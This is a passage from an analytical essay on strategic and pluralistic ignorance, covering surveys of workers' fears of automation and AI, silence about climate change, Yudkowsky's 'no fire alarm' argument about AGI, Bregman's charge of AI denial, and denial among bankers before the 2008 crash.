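Among workers who had not seen a score, 66% thought that employees in general would need more training in future, but only 50% thought so about people in their own occupation. Seeing the score did not reliably change either answer, so workers still seemed to treat their own occupation as an exception. It also did not lead them to choose safer occupations when the researchers asked what they would retrain as, perhaps because they knew as little about the automatability of other jobs as they had about their own.

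### The scores could be wrong too

Whether these workers were too optimistic depends on how accurate the scores are, which is uncertain. The Job-Futuromat assumes that people spend equal time on each core task. A clerk who spends most of her week on the one task that machines cannot do would be right to give her own job a lower number than the score. The scores also described the technology of 2019, so within a few years they may have been too low for some office jobs.

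Scores for what machines can do helped predict employment growth in earlier research, but they are not forecasts of job losses. Estimates of risk also vary widely with the method used. Lergetporer and colleagues mention one estimate, based on rating whole occupations, that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, and another, based on the tasks in individual jobs, that only about 9% of American workers had high-risk jobs. The choice of estimate therefore affects how many of the workers who felt safe seem to be in denial.

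### Workers who expected the worst

Americans in the same period did not seem especially optimistic about their own jobs. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. On average, respondents saw a 35% chance that they might lose their job, or not find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. About 18% saw no chance, 38% put the chance above half and 3% were certain. The average was 47% among workers who prepared and served food, and just over 20% among those in community and social services.

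Taken literally, these answers mean that workers expected more than a third of workers to lose out to machines by 2032. That hardly looks like collective optimism, although the word "might" may have raised the numbers, and people who have no idea sometimes say 50%. Golin and Rauh did not ask about other people's jobs, so the survey cannot show whether workers thought others were in even more danger.

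They then showed about half of the sample an average risk for their occupation. This figure was the average fear that workers in that occupation had reported in a 2020 survey, not an expert forecast. Some participants read that it came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. Participants who gave a lower answer were therefore not necessarily too optimistic, since others in their occupation may have been too afraid.

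Unlike the German workers, the Americans did not become more willing to retrain or change occupation. But when the figure was at least 50 points higher than their own answer, they put their chance of joining a union about nine points higher and wanted an average income tax rate about four points higher. So a worker who learns of a threat and does not plan to retrain may still have taken it seriously. She may think a union or the government would protect her better than retraining would.

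The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results. The German participants learned what machines could do, whereas the American participants learned what other people feared. Germany also subsidizes long training courses, sometimes in full, which may have made retraining seem more realistic.

Information about a worker's own occupation may matter more than a general warning. Ladreit (2022), as described by Golin and Rauh (2023), found that information about the whole economy changed people's views of automation in general but not of their own occupations. People may have been exempting themselves, or they may have been sensible, since a national figure is weak evidence about any one job. The texts Menon and Zhang used also covered many occupations at once, which may partly explain why the texts had so little effect.

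### Were workers too worried?

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) concluded in *The End of Work Feels Near* that workers tended to overestimate their risk of unemployment. In their early 2019 survey of Americans and Germans, a quarter were at least somewhat concerned that automation would make them unemployed within five years. Other researchers considered a smaller share of workers to be at high risk of replacement, even over one or two decades.

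A person can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a 10% chance of losing her job, so the number of people who are concerned can be much larger than the number at high risk without anyone exaggerating. When asked a more direct question, workers agreed with the researchers' estimates. Fewer than 10% thought that machines could replace 70% or more of their tasks within ten years.

Twice as many respondents expected higher unemployment in general. Some of that gap may be due to the time frames, because the question about their own jobs covered only five years and the one about general unemployment had no time limit. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1. Worry about one's own job was more common among people who had been unemployed and, especially in the United States, among those who did routine work. In the United States, worry about general unemployment depended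 more on politics, with left-wing respondents more worried than right-wing ones in similar jobs.

People may therefore answer the question about jobs in general from what they have read and how they vote, and the question about their own job from what they know about their work. This would produce a gap between the two answers even if nobody wanted to feel safe.

Arntz and colleagues gave some respondents reassuring information about a study of 17 countries in which the use of robots had not reduced total hours worked. This lowered concern about unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly as much as worry rose among Germans in highly automatable occupations who saw their scores. The comparison is rough because the surveys and questions were different, but it gives no sign that people accept good news about automation more readily than bad.

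### Who feels exposed now

All these surveys took place before ChatGPT's release or within weeks of it, and the jobs that seem most exposed have changed since then. *What is Work For?* reports that 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers surveyed in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026 thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. Its author, Julian Jacobs, works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, the AI company that supported the survey. He points out that the result matches recent estimates of which jobs AI can affect most.

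In Golin and Rauh's 2022 survey, by contrast, some of the most fearful workers prepared food or drove vehicles. Workers seem to have been more afraid when technology threatened their own jobs, which would be surprising if people in exposed jobs were generally refusing to see the danger.

The match is not very precise, because it compares only two broad groups, and white-collar workers include both translators and surgeons. The Indian sample may also account for part of the difference, since 84% of it was white-collar and Indians were especially likely to see automation as a threat to their careers.

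British and American workers in the survey expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves, but Danish and Indian workers expected the opposite. A universal tendency to feel safer than others would not easily explain this difference. The measure of harm to society also included effects on national politics, so some of the British and American gap may reflect distrust of politics rather than confidence about their own jobs.

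Some people who expect AGI to replace most workers complain that even those who agree with them expect to be spared, some because they are counting on a well-paid job at an AI company and others because they think their own work will always need a human. Such people surely exist, but they do not seem typical of workers who are well paid or close to the technology. In Golin and Rauh's survey, the top tenth of earners under 40 put their chance of losing work to automation at nearly 50%. After allowing for other differences, Ford found that people in information technology were about 16 points more likely than those in hospitality to expect a major impact on themselves.

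Some people are also right to expect that automation will have little effect on them. Workers aged 65 or over were about 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves, presumably because many would soon retire. An engineer with large savings might lose her job and still be financially secure.

### Optimists have no reason to look away

Workers who change their minds when they receive information, and then enroll in training, were uninformed rather than strategically ignorant. The German workers who raised their estimates did change their minds, but it is unknown whether they enrolled in training, because Lergetporer and colleagues asked about their intentions and did not follow up.

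Participants had one chance to act, at the end of the survey, when they could ask for more information about training courses and how to pay for them. Only 39% chose to see it. Workers who had seen their occupation's score were no more likely to do so than the others, so their greater willingness to train may not have been very strong.

The 61% who declined may have had reasons other than avoiding bad news. The offer was about courses, not risks, and it came at the end of a survey that typically took 16 minutes. Many participants also had practical reasons not to train. About 45% said they could not afford it, a similar share lacked their employer's support, and 35% lacked time. More than three quarters of workers already thought training was a good way to cope with structural change.

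The experiment also could not measure how many workers would have refused to see their score, because the researchers displayed it without giving them a choice.

Someone who sincerely expects to be spared has no reason to avoid learning her job's automation risk, because she expects good news. A worker who dreads the result suspects that her job is in danger, even if she tells a pollster otherwise. Researchers could test for such hidden doubts by offering occupation automation scores to workers who all say they are safe. If they sincerely felt safe, those in highly automatable occupations should accept about as often as the rest. If they refused more often, despite claiming equal confidence and trusting the scores just as much, some of them probably suspected that their jobs were at risk.

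## Silence among people who privately worry: the comparison with climate change

A worker who suspects that her job is in danger may hide this from a pollster and from the people she eats lunch with. If they are hiding the same suspicion, each of them will think the others are calm. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately share a view but each thinks the others do not. Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, give an example from the 1970s, when most white Americans supported desegregation but believed that most others supported segregation.

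Pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly assume that others don't share their views, competes with strategic ignorance as an explanation for inaction. A worker who stays silent for this reason knows about the danger and may think about it a lot. She needs to hear what other people think, and more facts about AI would not help her.

### How silence spreads

Suppose the payroll clerk works in an office of ten people who all worry about AI. At lunch she tries to tell whether worrying is normal. Nobody mentions AI, so she concludes that most of her colleagues aren't worried, and she keeps quiet to avoid looking foolish. The man across the table sees that she looks calm too, and he draws the same conclusion.

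She misreads her colleagues' silence. Suppose she starts by assuming that each colleague has an even chance of being worried. If she thinks a worried person would speak up 80% of the time, a colleague who says nothing has only a 17% chance of being worried. But if worried people speak up just 10% of the time, the chance is 47%, and she learns almost nothing from the silence. She has some evidence for the lower figure, since she is worried and silent herself. But she may think that she is quiet out of embarrassment and that they are quiet because they aren't worried.

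A group's silence can also depend on one person. Suppose one of ten colleagues would bring up AI unprompted, a second would join in once one person had spoken, a third once two had, and so on. All ten end up talking. If the first colleague is on holiday, nobody starts, and a visitor would probably think the other nine didn't care, although they are as worried as before.

### The smoke-filled room

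In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested whether people would wait for a cue from others even when they might be in danger. According to a textbook hosted by Central New Mexico Community College, participants filled out questionnaires in a small room, some alone and some in groups. After a few minutes the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror.

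Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, gives the results in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

| Who was in the room | How often anyone responded to the smoke |
| --- | --- |
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 groups out of 8 |
| One student and two actors who pretended not to care | 10% |

In the other five groups of three, nobody reacted even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups. Someone responded in only 38%, which is the rate expected if each student's chance of responding had fallen from 75% to about 15%.

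Students in groups may also have left the problem to somebody else, or noticed the smoke later because they were with others. These explanations work less well for the student with the two actors, who could see for several minutes that neither was going to do anything. The 38% is only approximate because it comes from just eight groups, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and considered the effect blatant.

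### A warm winter in Norway

The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a rural Norwegian town that kept quiet about a danger it accepted as real. *We Don't Really Want To Know* describes her interviews, observation and media analysis in the town, which she calls Bygdaby, from June 2000 to June 2001. That winter the first snow came two months late, ice fishing was impossible and the ski industry had to spend heavily on artificial snow. Newspapers linked the weather to global warming. Yet residents did not write letters to the editor, put pressure on politicians or use less fossil fuel, according to Penguin Random House's description of her book *Living in Denial*. A review from the Society of Environmental Journalists adds that they did not dispute the greenhouse effect but barely mentioned it in conversation.

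Norgaard calls this "socially organized denial", although nobody in the town denied the science. People knew about climate change in the abstract but kept it apart from their daily lives. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an extract from the book, one resident says it is depressing to sit down and think about the melting ice and the floods to come. Another holds his hands in front of his eyes and says, "People want to protect themselves a bit."

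These remarks sound more like strategic ignorance, in the sense of not dwelling on something, than like pluralistic ignorance. A resident who wrongly thought she was the only one worrying would have been glad to learn that her neighbors worried too. But people in Bygdaby may have known how their neighbors felt and avoided the subject to spare one another, as families sometimes do with an illness. In that case, a survey of the town's opinions would not have started a conversation.

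There are also less psychological explanations. A small town can do very little about the world's climate, and Norway was earning a great deal from oil. Norgaard also notes that the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming had dropped from 40% to 10%, so some residents may have been quiet because they weren't very worried. Her fieldwork is good evidence that people can accept a danger and still not talk about it, but a year in one town cannot show how much each reason contributed.

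### Wrong guesses about what others think

Geiger and Swim asked psychology students at Pennsylvania State University how concerned they thought other students were about climate change. In a screening survey, 65% of students described themselves as very concerned, concerned or cautious about climate change, and only 9% doubted it or did not believe in it. But in a pilot study of 89 students, only 30% thought that most other students were concerned.

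Some of the other 70% were nearly right. One common answer was a graph that showed most students in the middle of the scale. If the middle means "cautious" and "disengaged", 53% of students in the screening survey were there. The students who thought that most others doubted climate change were clearly wrong.

Six weeks after the screening, Geiger and Swim asked 305 students who did not doubt climate change to imagine working on a project in the library with four classmates when the conversation turned to the weather. The students rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who had thought that most students were doubtful averaged −0.85. Those who had correctly thought that most were concerned averaged −0.23, so they too leaned slightly toward saying nothing.

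Students who thought the others were doubtful also expected to look less competent if they spoke, though not less likable. Geiger and Swim conclude that people keep quiet because they fear losing respect. But in their statistical model, this fear accounted for only about 0.09 points of the 0.62-point difference, so most of the difference must have some other cause.

In a second study, the researchers changed what students believed about their classmates' opinions. Groups of 11 to 24 students entered their own opinions on electronic clickers, then saw a fake graph of the results showing either that most of the class was concerned or that most was not. Students were more willing to join a discussion when the graph showed that most of the class shared their view. This was equally true of those who doubted climate change, so correcting a misperception might encourage one side to speak and quiet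 the other. Everyone in a session saw the same graph, and the 194 students made up fewer than 20 sessions, so a few talkative classes could have affected the result.

The largest survey on the subject covered 129,902 people in 125 countries, mostly in national samples of about 1,000 (University of Bonn, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action*, 2024). In *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) report that 69% of the world's population would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and that 89% want their governments to do more. Interviewers also asked people what share of their country would give the 1%. The average guess was 43%, and people guessed too low in every country, according to Our World in Data.

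A gap of 26 points could discourage many people from acting, since people are often more willing to contribute to a common cause when they think others will. But people can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything. If many of the 69% who said yes would not pay, the 43% guess may be fairly close to the share who would, even though it is far below the share who said they would.

People also tend to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, whatever the subject, which can make any large majority look like pluralistic ignorance. This tendency doesn't fully explain the result, because it alone would not have pushed the average guess below 50%.

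Telling people what others really think may not change much. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), led by a different Geiger, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by about 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. The researchers then showed some participants the real figures, whereas many earlier experiments had used invented ones. This had little effect on climate action. It may have made people very slightly more willing to express their opinion, but the estimate was so small that there may have been no effect.

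The two Geiger studies suggest that misjudging others' views keeps some people from talking but isn't the main reason they don't act. Whose views they misjudge also seems to matter. In the 2016 study, students' willingness to speak was related to their beliefs about fellow students, but not to their beliefs about the American public. A national poll about AI might therefore do less to get a worried person talking than an honest remark from someone they know.

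### No fire alarm for AGI

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to explain why people put off responding to AGI. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) explains his claim as a prediction that no development in AI will make it common knowledge that being alarmed about AGI is acceptable rather than embarrassing.

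Yudkowsky's reason is that people will be able to dispute what every sign means, as they can with smoke. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess was easier for computers than they had supposed. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's later victory at the board game Go more seriously, but admitted that neither he nor anyone else could know whether it meant AGI was ten years away.

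Even inventors can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that a breakthrough can feel just as distant to the people working on it when it is a few years away as when it is decades away. These cases don't show that AGI is near, because other people have said "fifty years" and been right.

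He offers a test for people who think it is too early to act. They should imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive, and that everyone agrees on what to do about it. If acting now then feels much easier, he says, the date was not the reason they hesitated.

The test is useful, but a person could fail it for good reasons. If everyone else came to share her estimate, she would have more reason to trust it, and her own effort would be more likely to achieve something because others would be acting with her. An office worker who won't campaign alone for limits on AI but would join a crowd of a million may be thinking about whether the campaign would work rather than about her reputation.

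### Did anything in 2026 serve as an alarm?

Several events in 2026 could have served as an alarm. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) takes OpenAI's February announcement that one of its models had been "instrumental in creating itself" as a sign that AI is beginning to improve itself without limit. But the model had helped to debug its own training and diagnose test results, and a skeptic could reply with the kind of argument Yudkowsky expected, that engineers have always used software to build software.

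Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that could find and exploit serious weaknesses in computer systems, and at first gave it only to a small group of defenders. The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman complains that this did not make the front page of any major news site that day. If he is right, the warning was not prominent enough for people who heard it to know that others had heard it too.

Yudkowsky was partly wrong to expect that the heads of major AI research groups would keep writing articles about the folly of fearing extinction, almost until the end. Chatonsky points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 10–20% within thirty years. Some leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun, still dismiss the danger, but people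 who raise it in conversation in 2026 can at least cite respected figures who take it seriously.

Polls show that the public has become more worried about AI without giving it a higher priority. This is consistent with people noticing a danger but hearing no one warn of it, and also with people caring more about prices and the war with Iran. People don't always need such a warning to act, since voters in dozens of places limited data centers without first agreeing about AI.

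To show that there is pluralistic ignorance about AI, researchers would have to ask the same people what they think and what they expect others to say. For example, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If Americans guessed on average that only 15% would say this, many worried people would be underestimating how many others share their concern. The polls that found widespread concern about AI asked people only for their own views, so pluralistic ignorance about AI is still a conjecture.

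This silence seems more plausible about extinction than about jobs. People complain openly about AI taking jobs, and newspapers report polls on it every month, so workers may guess one another's views fairly well. They might even overestimate the worry. Extinction sounds like science fiction, and people who bring it up may have to explain how it would happen, so they may keep quiet for fear of seeming incompetent. One reader of Bregman's essay commented that they felt like "a deer in headlights" about AI, and suspected that millions of others felt the same. The reader may be right, but a survey would need to check this.

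### "The deniers are us"

Bregman thinks many people are loudly wrong about AI rather than silent. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), he tells his own side that "the deniers are us", arguing that educated liberals now deny AI's power as conservatives once denied climate change.

His main evidence is that both groups repeatedly abandoned one objection for another. Climate deniers first said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that warming wouldn't be so bad, and finally that it would cost too much to fix. AI skeptics, he says, first called chatbots autocomplete, then said they would never reason, then that no serious business used them, and then that the whole industry was a bubble. He names the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 2023 called such systems a "lumbering statistical engine", and the researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose phrase "stochastic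 parrots" became a slogan.

Bregman also gives an example of skeptics accepting a convenient number, the widely repeated finding that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects produced no measurable return. Following the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he says that the 95% includes the 80% of companies that had never run a pilot, and that about a quarter of those that had run one succeeded within six months. This is motivated disbelief if the people who repeated the figure would have checked an equally surprising one in AI's favor, but they may just have read the headline.

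The skeptics' apparent retreats from one position to another are weaker evidence, because different people may have held each position. A skeptic who said that AI would never reason, then changed their mind after it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, did what an honest doubter should do. The last position, that the industry is overvalued, is also compatible with the technology being powerful, as Bregman himself says of the nineteenth-century railways.

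Much of his own explanation also concerns a lack of information rather than denial. He thinks that many skeptics tried ChatGPT in 2023, saw it fail to write a limerick and never tried it again, and that journalists haven't told them what has changed. Later he describes calls to halt AI as the left's version of climate denial, because he thinks a halt wouldn't work. But people who want to stop AI because they think it is dangerous are hardly denying that it is powerful.

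Ordinary Democrats don't seem to think AI is harmless either, since they are more likely than Republicans to call its risks very serious. This doesn't refute Bregman, because people can worry about AI's effects and still underrate what it can do. But it suggests that his description fits some writers and academics better than it fits the voters who read them.

### Doubting a forecast is not denying a measurement

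Bregman compares the rising concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which Al Gore showed in his 2006 film, with the rising length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as estimated by the research group METR. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. Bregman gives the figures as 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026.

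Both lines are measurements, so insisting that AI can do no more than it could in 2023 is the same kind of mistake as disputing a thermometer. But the two lines support very different conclusions. Physicists can explain why carbon dioxide traps heat, and climate scientists overwhelmingly agree on the cause of the measured warming. Predicting mass unemployment or a loss of human control from AI's ability to complete longer coding tasks requires three assumptions that experts dispute: that the trend will continue, that it will carry over to other kinds of work, and that employers or developers will let the systems act on their own.

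The first assumption alone makes a large difference. Bregman says that AI's abilities are doubling every three months, although his own figures for 2022 to 2025 imply a little under four months. With a doubling every three months, the tasks would grow from 12 hours to a full working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. At one doubling a year, this would take more than seven years. METR's figures are also for tasks that a model completes about half the time, and many employers would want a higher success rate.

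Yudkowsky, who fears AGI more than almost anyone, says nobody can forecast when it will arrive. A person who doubts a particular date agrees with him on that point, so it would be odd to call her a denier.

Chatonsky, a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, says governments have responded to climate change with measures such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Paris Agreement and mandatory company disclosures, while AI has a few underfunded safety institutes and some voluntary commitments. He grants that the probability of losing control of AI is more uncertain than the climate risk, and that people dispute how it would happen. He still thinks AI deserves similar attention, because the worst outcome would be more final and might come sooner.

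The comparison is a little unfair because, by his own account, the climate institutions took forty years to build. His title also suggests that people choose not to see the risk, but part of his explanation is that there is less to see. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores provide evidence of climate change, while researchers have no reliable way to check whether a highly capable AI shares its makers' aims.

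Chatonsky wants a scientific panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, perhaps with a new assessment every six months, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone being in denial. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, when climate scientists agreed on much less than they do now, so disagreement about AI today is a poor reason to refuse such a panel. A panel could give the public better measurements, though people could still deny them.

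A simple way to tell an honest doubter from someone who will never concede is to ask for a prediction of something AI will not soon be able to do, and see whether they change their mind if it fails. Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes without breaking them. The other said that programs would not reach 80–90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, on which they then scored 50–60%. People who expect AGI soon could likewise name something that AI will do within two years if they are right.

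## Denial that spreads while it pays: the 2008 financial crash

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) cites an anecdotal account that some prominent Wall Street traders in the 2000s did not believe house prices could fall everywhere in the United States at once. Prices in 20 metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. The crash brought on the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression.

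Many people on Wall Street may not have been worried during the boom. They were earning a lot of money from it, and each person's confidence may have given the others a reason to stay confident. This differs from an office where everyone hides the same worry, and where one honest remark might end the silence.

### How denial spreads

In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) modeled when denial spreads through a group and when it dies out. The group's members work on a joint project, such as a bank's mortgage business, and all receive the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each member can face it or suppress it, for example by explaining it away. She then decides whether to keep putting effort into the project. While she waits for the outcome, she feels hope or dread in proportion to what she expects. When the project makes or loses money, each member's share depends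 on the others' actions as well as her own.

Suppressing bad news makes the wait more pleasant for her, but it also leads her to put effort into something she would otherwise have dropped. In the main version of the model, she cannot fool herself completely, because she knows that she tends to suppress bad news. Remembering good news therefore doesn't prove to her that the news was good.

Her choice also depends on how the others take the news. If they deny it and act in ways that harm her, her prospects get worse, so she has more to dread and more reason to deny the news herself. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". But if their denial benefits her, the news is less bad for her and easier to face, so she is less likely to deny it. His example is a bank whose staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. The loans still make some money, so one employee's excessive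 optimism helps the rest.

The members in this model don't learn from one another or try to fit in. The model also differs from pluralistic ignorance, because members who suppress the news really stop worrying.

### Two partners and a bad forecast

Suppose two partners own a small mortgage lender, and each decides whether to make another round of loans. Making them takes effort that she counts as a loss of 1. Each partner's loans earn 10 if the housing market is sound and lose 10 if it isn't, and the partners split all gains and losses equally. The market has a 90% chance of being sound. While they wait to find out, each partner feels hope or dread worth half the profit or loss she expects. The numbers are invented.

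Now they both learn that the market is unsound. The table gives one partner's total, including her feelings.

| | She faces the news | She denies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her partner faces it | 0 | −1.75 |
| Her partner denies it | −7.5 | −7 |

If both accept the news, neither lends and neither loses anything. If only her partner denies it, she loses 5 on her partner's loans and another 2.5 to dread beforehand. If she denies it too, she loses 10, plus 1 to the effort of denial, but in the meantime she thinks the market is probably sound, and that hope is worth 4 to her.

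Denial lowers her payoff by 6 through effort and losses, whatever her partner does. It also improves her feelings by 4.25 if her partner faces the news and by 6.5 if her partner denies it, so denial is better for her than facing the news only if her partner denies it too. The partners may therefore both face the news and lose nothing, or both deny it and end up with −7 each.

A group can settle into either pattern if

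(1 − *q*)(*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*<sub>L</sub>)

Here *q* is the chance of good news, *θ*<sub>H</sub> and *θ*<sub>L</sub> are what the project is worth after good and bad news, and *α* is the share of a member's outcome that depends on her own action. The right side is the loss the others' denial would cause her, which she avoids thinking about if she denies the news too. The left side is the hope she gives up because, as a habitual denier, she can't be sure her good news was real. For the two partners, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the condition holds. If the project were still worth something after bad news, the right side would be negative, so the condition could never hold.

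The condition guarantees only that both patterns are possible for some people. In this example, the partners' feelings count for half of the expected profit or loss. If they counted for less than about 0.46 of it, the partners would always face the news, and if they counted for more than 0.6, the partners would always deny it.

Worse news can end denial. If each partner's loans stood to lose 20 instead of 10, a partner would accept the news even if the other denied it. But Bénabou found that worse news can also push a realistic group into denial when each person's outcome depends mostly on what the others do.

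Denial also tends to spread from the top of an organization, because workers can lose their jobs over a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes rarely do the manager much harm. It is most likely among people who can't easily leave or who have a lot invested in the group. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and that most never moved out of it although they could have at nearly any point. Some may have been in denial, but many people simply leave their pensions alone.

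### Waiting for the screams

*Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) tested whether ignorance spreads in this way. At the University of Nottingham, 465 participants in 17 groups sat at computers with headphones on. They knew a lottery would decide whether everyone in their group heard a series of human screams at the end of the session or sat in silence. Each participant could find out the result right away or wait.

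Finding out was free, and each person who found out would lower the volume of any screams for the whole group by about 2 points out of 100, from 100 if nobody found out to 50 if everybody did. Someone who cared only about the noise would always find out.

The theory allows for people who always find out, people who never do, and people who avoid finding out when enough others avoid it too, because bad news would then be harder to bear. Sonderegger and colleagues added the opposite possibility, that some people may find out because many others stay ignorant. These people care mainly about whether their prospects are above or below a level they consider acceptable. If so many others stay ignorant that even waiting in doubt feels unacceptable, bad news can hardly make them feel worse, but good news would be a great relief.

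The researchers told some groups that 80% of an earlier group had avoided the answer, and told the others that 20% had. Participants who heard the higher figure expected 59% of their own group to avoid the answer, compared with 37% among the others. They also avoided it more often themselves (33% compared with 24%). They expected to be less happy if they learned that screams were coming, but no less happy if they learned that silence was. If they had only wanted to fit in, they should have expected to feel worse after learning either answer.

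The main result is not very strong. Its p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the calculation treats participants as independent even though the researchers gave everyone in a group the same message. Participants who heard the higher figure also unexpectedly thought the screams were more likely, which may have discouraged some of them from finding out.

Participants also said what they would do if various shares of their group avoided the answer.

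| What participants would do | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Always find out | 42% |
| Avoid the answer only if enough others do | 21% |
| Avoid the answer only if few others do | 19% |
| Always avoid the answer | 9% |
| Switch back and forth | 9% |

About a fifth of participants therefore avoided the answer only if enough others did, and about as many avoided it only if few enough others did. The message raised avoidance overall partly because of where people's expectations started. The first type starts avoiding the answer, on average, when about half the group does, and the higher figure raised their expectations past that point. The second type stops avoiding it at about 40%, but they already expected slightly more than that, so the message did not take them past their switching point. A message that moved expectations over a different range might have reduced avoidance.

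A few people who never want to know can make a large difference in some groups. The researchers simulated groups of 13 in which some people always avoid the answer and the rest follow others into ignorance. When the share who always avoid it rose from 10% to 20%, the median share of the group that stayed ignorant rose from 22% to 100%.

### What the bankers did with their own homes

A manager who sold mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and later said he had not seen the crash coming may have been lying. He may also have sincerely believed that house prices would hold up, or never have asked whether they would, because he was busy or because he suspected he wouldn't like the answer. It would be strategic ignorance only if he didn't ask because he feared the answer, or believed prices would hold up because he wanted to believe it.

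Some people in the business knew they were selling bad products. Emails that came out in lawsuits show people who helped issue mortgage-backed securities calling those securities garbage. But a trader could know that particular loans were bad and still expect rising house prices to cover the losses.

Cheng and colleagues examined how such people handled their own money to see whether awareness of the danger was wider. They picked middle managers who bought or issued securities based on mortgages and other loans from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006, and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. A manager who foresaw the crash should have sold his home, or at least not bought a bigger one, whatever he was telling his clients. They compared these managers with stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and with lawyers who didn't specialize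 in real estate.

The managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom, particularly by buying second homes and trading up to more expensive ones, and they did not sell before the fall. Their homes did significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups. Managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis did particularly poorly.

The managers may have bought homes because they had large bonuses to spend, although the analysts worked for similar firms and probably had good years too. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't tell whether any of the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing stocks. The purchases are also weak evidence of what the managers thought about loans to borrowers with poor credit, known as subprime loans, in other neighborhoods.

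Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most of these managers knew a crash was coming, though they don't show why the managers were wrong. Bénabou cites an earlier version of the study as evidence for his model, because the people with the most at stake in rising prices were too optimistic. In that preliminary version, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers, who also knew the market but worked outside the securities business, did better with their own homes. But people who already believed in housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business, in which case their jobs didn't cause their optimism.

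### What they left out and didn't discuss

In *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012), the economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny offer an explanation in which nobody wants to be ignorant. Investors want safe assets but overlook some unlikely outcomes. Banks then create securities that are safe in every case investors consider, but not if, for example, house prices fall nationwide. When investors notice the risk, they rush to sell.

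Bénabou describes research by Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), who found that the banks' own analysts understood fairly well how the securities would perform if house prices fell. But the analysts thought a fall was very unlikely, even after prices had started falling nationwide. The banks also kept many of the securities and lost heavily on them, which makes little sense if they were trying to pass a known danger on to somebody else. Analysts who keep a low estimate while the evidence turns against it may be showing motivated disbelief, or they may expect the fall to be brief.

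In *Fool's Gold* (2009), Gillian Tett, a Financial Times journalist who trained as an anthropologist, described a "social silence" around the trade in complex credit products. Much of the information was available, but specialists worked separately, and most outsiders thought the subject was too technical or dull to ask about. In *Anthro-Vision* (2021), she recalled a 2005 banking conference where the speakers showed charts and equations but hardly mentioned the people who had borrowed the money.

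Insiders can benefit from this kind of silence even if nobody planned it. A reporter who finds credit derivatives boring is rationally ignorant, while a banker whose bonus depends on them has reason to be glad that they bore her. Cheng and colleagues also mention a theory that some debt securities were designed to seem so close to riskless that nobody had an incentive to investigate them. A buyer who relied on that reputation was saving effort and would probably have welcomed a warning.

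### "Nobody could have known"

In *Rationalities of Ignorance* (2012), William Davies and Linsey McGoey argued that people in finance could benefit from uncertainty before the crash and then use it to deflect blame afterwards. If the crash was unforeseeable, nobody was at fault for failing to foresee it. McGoey's term "ignorance alibi" fits this case because bankers and regulators had duties for which they could be held accountable.

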